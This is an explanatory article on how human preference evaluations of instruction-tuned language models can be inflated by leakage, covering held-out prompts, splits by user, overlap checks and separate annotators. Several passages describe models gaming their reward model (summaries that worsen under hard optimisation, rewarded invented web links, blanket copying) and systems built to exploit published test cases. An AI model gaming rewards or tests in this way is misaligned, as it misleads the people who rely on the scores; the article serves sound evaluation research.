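# Held-out prompts and separate annotators in human evaluation of instruction-tuned language models

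## What does a human preference evaluation measure, and what can leak into it?

In a human preference evaluation, people called annotators read two answers to the same request, or prompt, and choose the one they like better. Developers run these evaluations on instruction-tuned language models, which have extra training in following written requests. The main result is usually a win rate, the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred the new model's answer to that of a fixed baseline, such as an older model.

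The historical reference case is OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-3, a model that simply continued text, was turned into this family of models. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. That figure depends on the two models, but also on the team of roughly forty contractors, the guidelines they worked from and the prompts they saw. The same team had produced the data that trained InstructGPT, so the 85% alone does not show how much of the preference would carry over to other people with new requests.

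### Why people do the judging

A request for a short story about a bear at the beach has no answer key, unlike an arithmetic problem, since two good stories may not share a sentence. Most of what people asked of OpenAI's early models was open-ended in this way. Ouyang and colleagues reported that about 57% of their prompts were open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were classification and question answering. A test made only of questions with fixed answers would have missed most of what people used the models for.

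Open-ended text can also be scored automatically. ROUGE, the long-standing standard for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) compared ROUGE scores with annotators' choices. On pairs of summaries from models trained only to imitate human examples, the summary that annotators preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. On pairs from a better model, trained with human feedback, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. Language models now do some of this judging in place of people, and a later section covers the problems that raises.

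### One comparison from start to finish

*Llama 2* (2023) describes in an appendix a fairly typical evaluation of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The team collected over 4,000 prompts, some of them single requests and some whole conversations. For each prompt, an annotator saw two answers side by side, one from Llama 2-Chat and one from a competitor such as ChatGPT, randomly labelled Model A and Model B. The annotator rated which answer was better, meaning more helpful while also safe and honest, on a seven-point scale from "A is much better" through "About the same" to "B is much better". Three annotators judged each pair, and the team reported the results as wins, ties and losses.

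OpenAI's version required more work from annotators, who rated each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as made-up facts, and then ranked all the answers to the prompt. OpenAI encouraged them to declare ties when two answers seemed about equally good.

The random order matters because people favour whatever comes first. In August 2009 Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, began shuffling equally scored answers instead of listing them by age. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment and found that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when positions were random. A developer who always put the new model on the left could inflate its win rate through this bias. Hiding the models' names similarly prevents bias from loyalty and reputation.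 For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), researchers kept the key linking A and B to the systems in a private file and used it only after the annotators had finished.

A human preference evaluation produces a tally of wins, ties and losses. *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (2026) compared a new system with its baseline in 600 blinded comparisons and reported 294 wins, 187 ties and 119 losses. Nearly a third of the judgments were ties, so the win rate depends heavily on how ties are counted. It is 49% if they count as non-wins, 65% if each counts as half a win, and 71% if they are excluded.

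A preference evaluation measures how a particular group of readers, following particular guidelines, reacts to answers to a particular set of prompts. It does not measure correctness. On factual questions, Meta's team noticed cases where both models had the facts right and annotators chose Llama 2-Chat for its style. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that their annotators had not written the prompts and had to guess from the text what the writer wanted. The results can still be very useful if the readers and prompts resemble the ones the developer cares about.

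### How often annotators agree

Inter-annotator agreement is the rate at which two annotators make the same choice on the same comparison. Stiennon and colleagues exclude comparisons in which either annotator was indifferent. An annotator who picks at random between two answers would agree with another annotator 50% of the time on average.

The rate at which annotators agree with each other tends to be between 70% and 80%. In the summary study, it was 72% on the training data. For InstructGPT, it was 72.6% among the annotators who produced training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had produced none. So two people who are both trying to do the job well will disagree on about one comparison in four.

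Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement between annotators. One of the harder comparisons in the summary study was between two summaries of a Reddit post by a bride who was anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother. The first summary conveyed the general situation but attributed to her a doubt she had not expressed. The second was accurate but left out most of the post. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second, and it's hard to say that either group was wrong.

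People are not especially consistent with themselves either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in which one person had rated answers to two similar prompts. In PRISM, a widely used data set, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of such pairs. That is a large share, though some of the gaps may be deliberate because the prompts were not identical.

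High agreement among annotators doesn't guarantee that their judgments are good. The researchers in the summary study agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% after discussing them. Discussion may have raised agreement by correcting errors, by producing a shared view that outsiders don't hold, or both.

### Where human judgments enter training

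InstructGPT's training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps.

1. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts here, and annotators had written most of the prompts as well as the answers.
2. Annotators compare answers that models have produced, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the data add up quickly.
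3. The language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts for this step.

The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. Training adjusts these numbers so that they fit the annotators' choices under the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

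Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A.

Human judgments enter training directly in the first two steps, as examples in the first and choices in the second. In the third step nobody reads the answers, and annotators' preferences reach the language model only through the reward model, which imitates them imperfectly. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward model's score, including quirks that annotators would not prefer, so OpenAI added a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. When Stiennon and colleagues deliberately optimised harder and harder against an early reward model, annotators found that the summaries first improved and then got worse. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

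This is a good reason to use human annotators for the final evaluation instead of trusting the reward model's score. But these annotators are often the same people whose choices were used to train the reward model.

### What counts as leakage

Data leakage is an older problem than language models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it should predict, created by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship doesn't hold in the wider world that the claim is about, so the test score is usually too high. Their survey found errors in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers.

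In a preference evaluation, leakage is any path by which information from training reaches the test and raises the score without making the model better for new users. The last condition is needed because RLHF is meant to carry information from annotators into a model. A model that has learned that people dislike rambling answers will win more comparisons, but this isn't leakage, because the model is also better for new users.

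Kapoor and Narayanan count having the same people in training and test data as leakage unless the claim is about those same people, a rule that also applies well to preference evaluation. One of their cases is a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but tested on patients who also appeared in the training data. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, accordingly recommends keeping all data from one patient on the same side of the split. By the same logic, a developer can soundly claim that its forty contractors prefer the new model even if they trained it, but needs evidence from other people to claim that its users will prefer it.

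It is sometimes hard to tell whether a model has learned what people prefer or what the annotation guidelines reward. InstructGPT often hedged when a simple question had a plain answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. The hedging reflects people's preferences only if users want it, and annotators who follow the same guidelines are poorly placed to judge whether they do.

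### What training and test can share

Five main things can leak into a human preference evaluation. The two standard precautions are held-out prompts, which developers keep out of all training data, and annotator separation, which means using judges who produced none of that data. The two precautions address leaks in different rows of the table.

| Shared element | Example | Standard precaution |
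|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A request for a cover letter is in the training data, and a reworded copy of it is in the test. | Held-out prompts, with near-copies removed |
| Prompt writers | One customer sends a hundred requests built on a single template, and half of them land in the test. | Held-out prompts in the stricter form, with no user on both sides |
| Annotators | A contractor who favoured bulleted answers during training judges the final model and favours them again. | Annotator separation |
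| Written guidelines | Annotators read in both phases that cautious answers are better, so hedging wins in both. | Neither |
| Test results | A team runs ten versions of its model through the test and announces the best score. | Neither |

Most measurements of these effects come from tasks with right answers, so they show that the mechanisms are real but not how many points they could shift a win rate.

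Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three data sets in which small groups of paid workers wrote the questions or sentences. A language model could often tell which of the most productive workers had written an example. When the researchers tested only on workers absent from training, accuracy on one data set, OpenBookQA, fell by up to 23 points compared with a random split. Results on the other two were mixed. The researchers concluded that test annotators should be different people from training annotators. Their finding applies more directly to prompt writers than to judges, because choosing between two answers reveals less about the person choosing than writing text does.

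Annotation guidelines also influence what workers write. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the sample questions that workers saw when writing 14 data sets. On average, about 73% of a data set's samples followed one dominant wording pattern, and workers repeated that pattern in roughly 60% of the examples they wrote, in both training and test sets. Models trained on the full data scored higher on examples with the pattern, by an average of about 7% for smaller models and 3% for larger ones. Using different workers to write the test sets would not have helped much if they had read the same samples.

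In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) tested how much selecting models by their test scores inflates those scores, using controlled experiments on 2,047 tabular data sets. Performance was measured by AUC, which shows how well a model tells two classes apart (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Choosing among model configurations by their test scores inflated AUC by 0.040 on average, and keeping the best of ten random restarts inflated it by 0.045. The inflation from restarts had disappeared by 5,000 rows. Many preference tests have only a few hundred comparisons, so luck can easily affect their results, although Roth leaves open whether the findings apply to text.

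OpenAI took both standard precautions with InstructGPT. It split prompts by user and hired a second group of annotators to repeat the evaluation. It also changed the guidelines between phases. Annotators put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. This weakens the link in the fourth row, although the same researchers were responsible for both sets of guidelines. For the last row, the best protection is to keep the people who build the model away from the test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's modelling teams had no access to the human-evaluation prompts for those models. A team that never sees the prompts can still pick a version that scored well by chance if it sees enough scores.

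## How is a test set built from prompts the model has never seen?

OpenAI took the test prompts for InstructGPT from its customers. In early 2021 it released a first version of the model through its API, the service that lets outside developers send text to its models. Customers could try the model in the Playground, a web page for typing in a prompt and reading the reply. Whenever a user switched to an InstructGPT model, a message warned that OpenAI could train later models on the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used only Playground prompts, not those sent by customers' finished products, because consent was easier to get in the Playground.

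OpenAI had few suitable prompts for training the first version of the model because people rarely gave plain GPT-3 instructions, so annotators wrote them. They made up some tasks, wrote some instructions with several worked examples, and based other prompts on uses that people had mentioned when applying for API access. Annotator-written prompts make up almost 90% of the SFT training data, but the final test contains only customers' prompts. Learning how the forty annotators phrase requests would therefore have helped the model little in the test.

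### From raw prompts to a test set

Developers use a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, to make choices while building the model. Ouyang and colleagues prepared all three sets in four steps.

1. They removed near-copies by looking for prompts that share a long opening passage.
2. They kept at most about 200 prompts per user.
3. They assigned whole users, instead of single prompts, to the training, validation or test set.
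4. They filtered personal information out of the training prompts, so that the model wouldn't learn customers' private details.

The first step, searching for shared openings, and the third, splitting by user, handle different kinds of copies. The paper's appendix lists sample prompts that imitate real ones, and a chat prompt opening "The following is a conversation with an AI assistant" appears in the samples for both InstructGPT and GPT-3. If many customers use the same opening, splitting by user can still put similar prompts in both the training and test sets, but a search for shared openings should find them. Another sample is a news article followed by "Tl;dr:", which asks for a summary. Two such prompts with different articles have no opening in common, so only the split by user can keep one customer's summary requests in the same set.

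Ouyang and colleagues describe the cap and the split as by user in their main text but by organisation in the appendix. The difference matters if people at one company share a template, because a split by user could put one person's prompts in training and another's in the test, which a split by organisation would prevent.

| Used for | Set | Annotators' prompts | Customers' prompts | Average per customer |
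|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Training | 11,295 | 1,430 | 1.65 |
| SFT | Validation | 1,550 | 103 | 1.87 |
| Reward model | Training | 6,623 | 26,584 | 5.35 |
| Reward model | Validation | 3,488 | 14,399 | 27.96 |
| Reinforcement learning | Training | 0 | 31,144 | 6.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | Validation | 0 | 16,185 | 31.55 |
| Final evaluation | Test | 0 | 3,196 | 1.81 |

Dividing the 3,196 test prompts by the average of 1.81 per customer gives about 1,770 customers. The same calculation gives about 5,000 customers for the reward model's training prompts but only about 515 for its validation prompts. So the validation set consists largely of requests from heavy users, while the test set contains only a few requests each from many people. That is good for a test, because the same number of requests is more informative when they come from more people.

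The test prompts were also somewhat shorter, with a median of 49 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 62 for the customer prompts used in reinforcement learning. The test set therefore does not exactly match the training data, even though both came from the same platform.

### Why a random split fails

A simpler method would be to put a random tenth of the prompts in the test set. Suppose one customer runs a shop and sends 200 prompts, each with a different product description followed by the same request for a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents. A search for shared openings would miss the repetition because the shared text comes last. A random split would put about 20 of these prompts in the test set and 180 in the training set. The chance that all 200 end up in the same set is about 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion.

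The test combines new product descriptions with a request that was already used in training. Annotators ranked advertisements written for exactly this request, and the reward model learned what they liked, perhaps a short headline and no mention of the price. The language model then wins some of the 20 test comparisons because of what it learned about this particular template, and a customer with a different template would benefit less. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wins 90% of comparisons on familiar templates and 70% on new ones. If a quarter of the test uses familiar templates, the developer will report a win rate of 75%, but customers with new templates would see 70%.

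This also happens with customers who send few prompts. If a customer has sent just two prompts and one of them is in the test set, there is a 90% chance that the other is in training. For a customer with five prompts, the chance that at least one of the other four is in training is 1 − 0.1^4, or 99.99%. So under a random split, almost every test prompt from a returning customer is related to one in the training data. Splitting by user prevents this without anyone having to decide how similar two prompts must be to count as related.

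A random split may test very little, as an experiment on questions with right answers suggests. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into halves and trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on one half, using worked solutions from a stronger model. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, accuracy on the held-out half rose from 66% to 87%, about as high as on the half used for training. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a separate benchmark of detective mysteries, stayed at about 28%.

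This suggests that the model had learned something specific to MuSR problems, which testing on the unseen half could not detect. TrueDetective is a weak control, though, because Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on it before and after training. The effect also varies a lot between benchmarks. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, training on half of the problems raised accuracy on the other half by only about 2 points.

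### A second test set for fairness to GPT-3

Splitting by user doesn't solve another problem, which is that customers wrote the Playground prompts for InstructGPT. GPT-3 continues text, so its users learned to write the beginning of the text they wanted. One sample GPT-3 prompt reads "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." A sample InstructGPT prompt instead asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

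GPT-3 can do badly on a prompt of the first kind because of phrasing that an experienced GPT-3 user would have avoided. In an example the researchers chose to illustrate the difference, someone asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments. That is a reasonable way to continue a page of writing exercises, but useless to someone who wanted a story. If the test contains only prompts like this, part of InstructGPT's win rate will come from the way customers phrased their requests.

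Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 models, again using only customers who were absent from training. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This is fairly strong evidence that phrasing alone doesn't explain InstructGPT's lead. The second set has its own weaknesses, since it is often hard to tell what a GPT-3 user wanted. One sample prompt is the line "I like to play Call of Duty" repeated four times, and an annotator can only guess what a good answer would be.

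### Choices made on the validation prompts

Developers can use prompts they never train on to choose between models. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the data. After the first pass, the models got worse at predicting annotators' example answers to validation prompts, a standard sign of too much training. But reward-model scores and people's ratings kept improving with more passes, so they chose the final SFT models by reward-model score on the validation set.

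The researchers also used the validation prompts to choose a baseline. To help GPT-3 follow instructions, they also tested it with a prefix, a passage placed before each prompt. Two of the researchers competed to find the best one, each spending an hour with GPT-3 to come up with their two best prefixes. The winner was the prefix that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on the validation prompts.

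None of this exposed the test prompts, because they came from different customers. Choosing by validation score inflates that score, as in Roth's experiments with repeated selection, but it doesn't inflate the score on a separate test set. The reward model's bias does carry over, because it was trained on the training annotators' judgments, so each choice favoured models whose answers would appeal to those annotators. Using unseen prompts doesn't prevent this. The prefixed GPT-3 had the same advantage, which makes that comparison more even.

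### How developers search for overlap

Developers can split prompts by user only if they know who wrote each one. Teams that train on public data sets or web text often don't know this, so they compare the test prompts with the training text instead. Three methods are common, and each misses some of the overlap.

The usual check flags a test prompt if 13 consecutive words or tokens also occur in the training data. It takes little compute, and unrelated texts rarely share a run that long by chance. But it misses paraphrases that break up the run, and it can't flag a prompt of fewer than 13 words, such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career," which has 11. A quarter of InstructGPT's test prompts had 17 tokens or fewer, so a check of this kind would have had few runs to compare in those prompts.

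**MinHash.** This method estimates what share of their pieces two texts have in common. If A and B are the sets of words or short phrases in two texts, the similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of pieces in both texts divided by the number in either. Comparing every pair of texts in full would take too long. A computer instead assigns a random-looking number to each piece and keeps only the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number is equal to J, so repeating this with a hundred or so different numberings gives a good estimate.

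MinHash can find copies with scattered edits. If someone replaces every tenth word of a 100-word prompt in which no word repeats, the two versions have no run of 13 words in common. They still share 90 of 110 words, so J is 0.82 if the pieces are single words. MinHash does badly on templates with long inserts. Two prompts that share a 20-word instruction but contain different 200-word articles have a J of only about 0.05, while the 13-word check would catch them. Neither method catches paraphrases that use different words.

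An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing these lists can catch paraphrases, but two texts can also have similar lists just because they are about the same subject. When Spiesberger and colleagues looked at pairs of programming problems with a similarity above 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, between 60% and 85% were real duplicates, so a person or a language model still has to check the candidates.

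The method used to check for overlap can change the result considerably. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ICON²*, compared their training data with the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used test in which a language model picks the better answer. Matching runs of 13 tokens flagged three test prompts (about 0.4%), while GPT-4 Turbo, comparing prompts by meaning, flagged about 26 (3.2%). For UltraFeedback, a public data set that many developers train on, the counts were two and about 43. The larger counts aren't exact either, because they depend on what GPT-4 Turbo treats as the same prompt, but a developer who had run only the first check would have concluded that there was almost no overlap.

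In *BridgeAlign*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), some of them from Alibaba's Qwen Team, trained models on 210,000 synthetic examples in the humanities and social sciences. For a human evaluation, they took 120 prompts from public benchmarks. Annotators preferred their model to the strongest competing method in 50% of comparisons and the competitor in 31%. Both 13-word matching and MinHash found 0.00% overlap between the training data and the benchmarks they checked. Neither method can detect a thorough paraphrase, so the researchers were wrong to conclude that this result also ruled out paraphrases of test prompts, though their model's lead may be genuine. The training prompts were also long, averaging around 250 tokens, and full of details about genre, length and persona, so they would rarely have matched a benchmark's wording even where the task was the same.

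Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much the standard checks miss. They searched Olmo 3's training data for problems that were equivalent to benchmark problems but worded differently, using embeddings to find candidates and a language model to judge them. They found at least one match for every MBPP exercise and for about 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest questions. They then ran several published checks on the confirmed pairs. No single check removed more than 6.5% of the pairs, and all the checks together removed 11% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, which probably removed many of the easily detected copies, so the checks would presumably catch a larger share in raw data.

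The missed duplicates can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues added reworded versions of half the MuSR problems to ordinary training data. For each problem, they added four versions per 10,000 training examples, a rate they estimated from real data. Three models then had about 10 to 11 points higher accuracy on the other half of MuSR than after training on clean data.

Even exact copies of test questions sometimes end up in training data. One of Olmo 3's training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles that the Olmo team used in its own evaluation. The team has since fixed the mistake.

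Some newer tools try to combine the speed of word matching with tolerance for rewording. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search method for very large text collections that allows approximate matches. It lists 36 benchmark questions that only the approximate search flagged, with the results of checking them by hand. In one case, the training text explained the difference between direct and alternating current, which was the subject of the question.

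Duplicates are harder to define for open-ended prompts. Spiesberger and colleagues count two problems as duplicates if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. This works well for programming, but it is less clear whether a request for a nurse's cover letter duplicates a request for a teacher's. Learning to write good cover letters in general isn't leakage, but learning one customer's favourite layout may be. Text comparison can't reliably tell these cases apart. Splitting by user avoids having to distinguish them, which is a good reason to prefer it where the records exist.

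### New writers and secret prompts

A developer without customers can ask people to write test prompts. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Meta language model on 1,000 examples and split into two groups to write prompts. Group A wrote 200 of the training prompts and another 50 for choosing between versions of the model. Group B wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and the other 70 came from AskReddit, a public forum for questions.

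This is a split by user on a very small scale. Its main weakness is that the writers were colleagues. Zhou et al. acknowledge in a footnote that the groups had significant contact beforehand, which left shared assumptions visible in the data. Of the 50 test prompts they examined, 43 had a training example somewhat related in format, such as another request for advice or another letter.

They also tested prompts without such a relative, adding 13 unusual ones to the seven they already had, and judged the model's answers themselves. Four of the 20 answers (20%) failed to meet the request, compared with six of the original 50 (12%). With so few prompts, the difference could easily be chance.

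Test prompts written after the training data is finished can't have been copied into it, but they aren't independent of it if the same people wrote both. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), three teams collected training data, and then each team's leader wrote 50 new test prompts. The researchers used embeddings to find the ten training prompts closest to each test prompt. For two of the leaders, most of the ten came from their own team's data in 48 and 47 of the 50 cases. This may reflect the teams' subjects as much as the leaders' habits. Either way, the new prompts were mostly the kinds of questions the teams had already collected, so the test could reveal little about how the model would handle other people's questions. Familiarity would have helped the model less if each leader had written on a different team's subject, or if outsiders had written the prompts. Websites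 where the public votes on answers go further, since their visitors constantly supply new prompts.

Good test prompts can also lose their value once developers have seen them, because developers may then write training examples that resemble the test, deliberately or not. Meta prevented this by not letting the teams building Llama 3 see its human-evaluation prompts. If an evaluator publishes the prompts, outside developers can do the same thing.

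*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark built around requests for specialist advice, shows how large the effect of publishing test cases can be at the extreme. The researchers published 30% of the cases, kept 70% private, and then built two systems to exploit the public ones. One was a version of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash that received the public cases and the experts' recommendations along with each question. The other was a small medical model trained on the public cases. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

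A gap like this is useful for detecting cheating or accidental exposure, but an evaluator can look for it only if part of the test has stayed private. The gap would probably be smaller in a preference evaluation, where there is no expert answer to memorise. Keeping prompts secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are sensible or varied, and it doesn't help if the prompts are very similar to the training data.

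### New users, familiar uses

InstructGPT's test customers were new, but they had much in common with the training customers. Both groups used the same website, and for most of the project they came from a waiting list that OpenAI had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues note that this biased the group towards the company's own networks. The test set also left out requests that customers' finished products sent to the models, which may have differed from what people typed when experimenting on the website.

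The prompts were also similar in language. About 96% of those in the full data set were in English, and the true share may have been higher because the language detector made mistakes. The full data set included more than 20 other languages, but if the test set had the same mix, at most about 130 of its 3,196 prompts were in any of them. The researchers give examples of InstructGPT answering questions in French and about computer code, but they did not measure how often it succeeded. Failing every Albanian prompt would have barely changed an overall win rate of 85%.

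To learn about new kinds of use, a developer has to collect prompts from somewhere else. For questions with right answers, Spiesberger and colleagues similarly recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field alongside the main one. Their results show why scores on the second benchmark are hard to predict. Training on MuSR problems did not improve accuracy on the detective mysteries, but training on reworded MBPP exercises raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, from 55% to 67%.

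They also discuss a reason not to worry about this. If developers train on every common use, a model can serve most people well even if it handles unfamiliar tasks poorly. A company that only wants to know whether next month's Playground customers will prefer the new model should test it on prompts from Playground customers whose prompts were not used in training. If it wants to sell the model to hospitals, it should collect prompts from hospital staff.

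## Why might a model please its own annotators more than anyone else?

Test prompts from new customers show how a model handles unfamiliar requests, but the annotators judging its answers may be the same ones whose preferences were used to train it. If most of a developer's annotators like bulleted lists and few check facts, the reward model learns to score lists and confident claims highly, and the language model learns to produce more of both. When the same annotators compare the new model with an older one, they choose the new one partly for these features. Other readers may find the lists annoying or notice that the claims are false.

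### What a reward model learns from choices

A reward model is usually trained on annotators' choices without their reasons, so it can learn to reward anything that is more common in the chosen answers. That includes the accuracy and clarity the developer wants, but also the tone and layout annotators like, features favored by the shortcuts they take to save time, and features that merely happened to appear in the better answers.

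*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one such shortcut at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers told annotators that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward only honest answers. The annotators still often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, evidently because many of them didn't take the few seconds needed to click on the links. A reward model trained on their choices gets little training signal for distinguishing working links from invented ones.

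The reward model usually has no information about who made each choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the standard formula assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences. If half of them like a formal tone and half dislike it, their choices roughly cancel out. A preference affects the reward model if many annotators share it, or if one annotator who holds it supplies a large part of the data.

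When Bai and colleagues compared choices on about 320 pairs of answers, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time. They agreed slightly more often with the largest reward model, which had learned from those annotators, probably because individual mistakes averaged out in training. The researchers suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, so the comparison is only suggestive.

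But averaging can also make a model learn the wrong thing. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build better reward models, mixing pairs that reflected opposite preferences tended to make the models learn superficial cues such as text format. Perhaps the disagreements about content cancelled out, leaving format as the most consistent signal.

### How training magnifies a small preference

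Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference of the annotators into a strong habit of the model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give a formula for the model that would do best on the reward model's score minus the penalty for drifting:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β).

Here ρ(y|x) is the starting model's chance of giving answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the trained model's chance of giving it, r is the reward model's score, and β is the strength of the penalty.

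Suppose a bulleted list adds 0.2 to an answer's score. On the usual scale, that means annotators choose the version with the list 55% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for their main models. Since 0.2/0.05 is 4 and e^4 is about 55, the best possible model would multiply the odds of a list by 55. If the starting model used lists in 10% of its answers, and the answers were otherwise equally good, the trained model would use them in 86%.

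Real training doesn't fully reach this optimum. In a test where they knew the true reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that their trained models fell significantly short, although longer training mostly closed the gap. The example still shows why a habit too weak to notice in the training data can be obvious in the finished model.

The reward model may already exaggerate a preference before reinforcement learning starts. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model favored length more than people did. They asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then asked other people to compare the versions. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

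### Evidence from annotators who write

In their experiments on workers' writing habits, Geva and colleagues also measured how much a model improves when given a code identifying each example's writer. Two of their three data sets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, consist of multiple-choice questions. For the third, MNLI, workers received a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. They trained BERT, then close to the best language model available, with and without the code.

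| Data set | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The code contains nothing about science or common sense, so it can help only because writers have habits that correlate with the right answer. For instance, a writer might tend to make wrong options shorter. The gains are modest, and the one on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance.

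The model could often identify a question's writer without the code. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and the model identified that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8. F1 combines the share of that person's questions that the model found with the share of its attributions to that person that were correct, and its maximum is 1.

Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by up to 23 points for unseen writers. When the researchers held out five groups of five less productive writers, it fell by at least 12 points for every group. On the other two data sets, it fell for about half of the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and up to 5 on MNLI.

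Some of the new writers might have written harder questions. To test this, the researchers held out each data set's five most productive writers one at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's examples into the training data and removed the same number of other examples. A few examples shouldn't help much if the questions were just hard, but accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all five writers in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had needed to see how these people wrote. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, so difficulty probably explains most of the differences there. MNLI is also far larger and depends less on a few people.

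These annotators wrote examples rather than judging answers, so the closest parallel in RLHF is supervised fine-tuning. If the people who wrote its example answers later judge the model, they may be comparing a style close to their own with someone else's. *LoRe* (2025), a method for fitting reward models to individual users, uses a similar test for judges, measuring accuracy separately for users whose choices were in the training data and for new users. For an ordinary reward model, a large gap between the two would suggest that it had learned the habits of particular people.

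### Summaries that copied

An early RLHF experiment at OpenAI is a clearer example of annotators' habits affecting a model. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Workers hired through the data company Scale AI provided about 60,000 judgments for each type of text, choosing the best of four summaries each time. Workers from Scale also did the final evaluation, following the same instructions as in training.

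The annotators preferred the model's summaries to summaries written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. The model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the original 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, so these results don't show that it wrote much better than people, which would have been remarkable for a model of that era. Against a baseline that repeats the first three sentences of the original, it won only 45% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 40% on news.

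Part of the explanation is that copying is a safe way to be accurate. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate. For a model that had only imitated human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. Ziegler and colleagues didn't think accuracy could explain why annotators also preferred copied sentences to summaries by people. They suspected that some annotators looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

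Agreement rates give weak evidence that the annotators shared a habit that the researchers lacked. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, two annotators agreed 46% of the time and two researchers agreed 61% of the time, but an annotator and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. The evidence is weak because the estimates have errors of several percentage points and the pattern didn't appear on another task, picking the happiest continuation of a story.

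Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had trained it. Such a test shows whether the model has learned what they reward, but not whether they reward the right things. Using more annotators from the same group doesn't solve this problem. Three annotators judged each comparison and the majority decided, which reduces individual errors but keeps any habit that most of them share.

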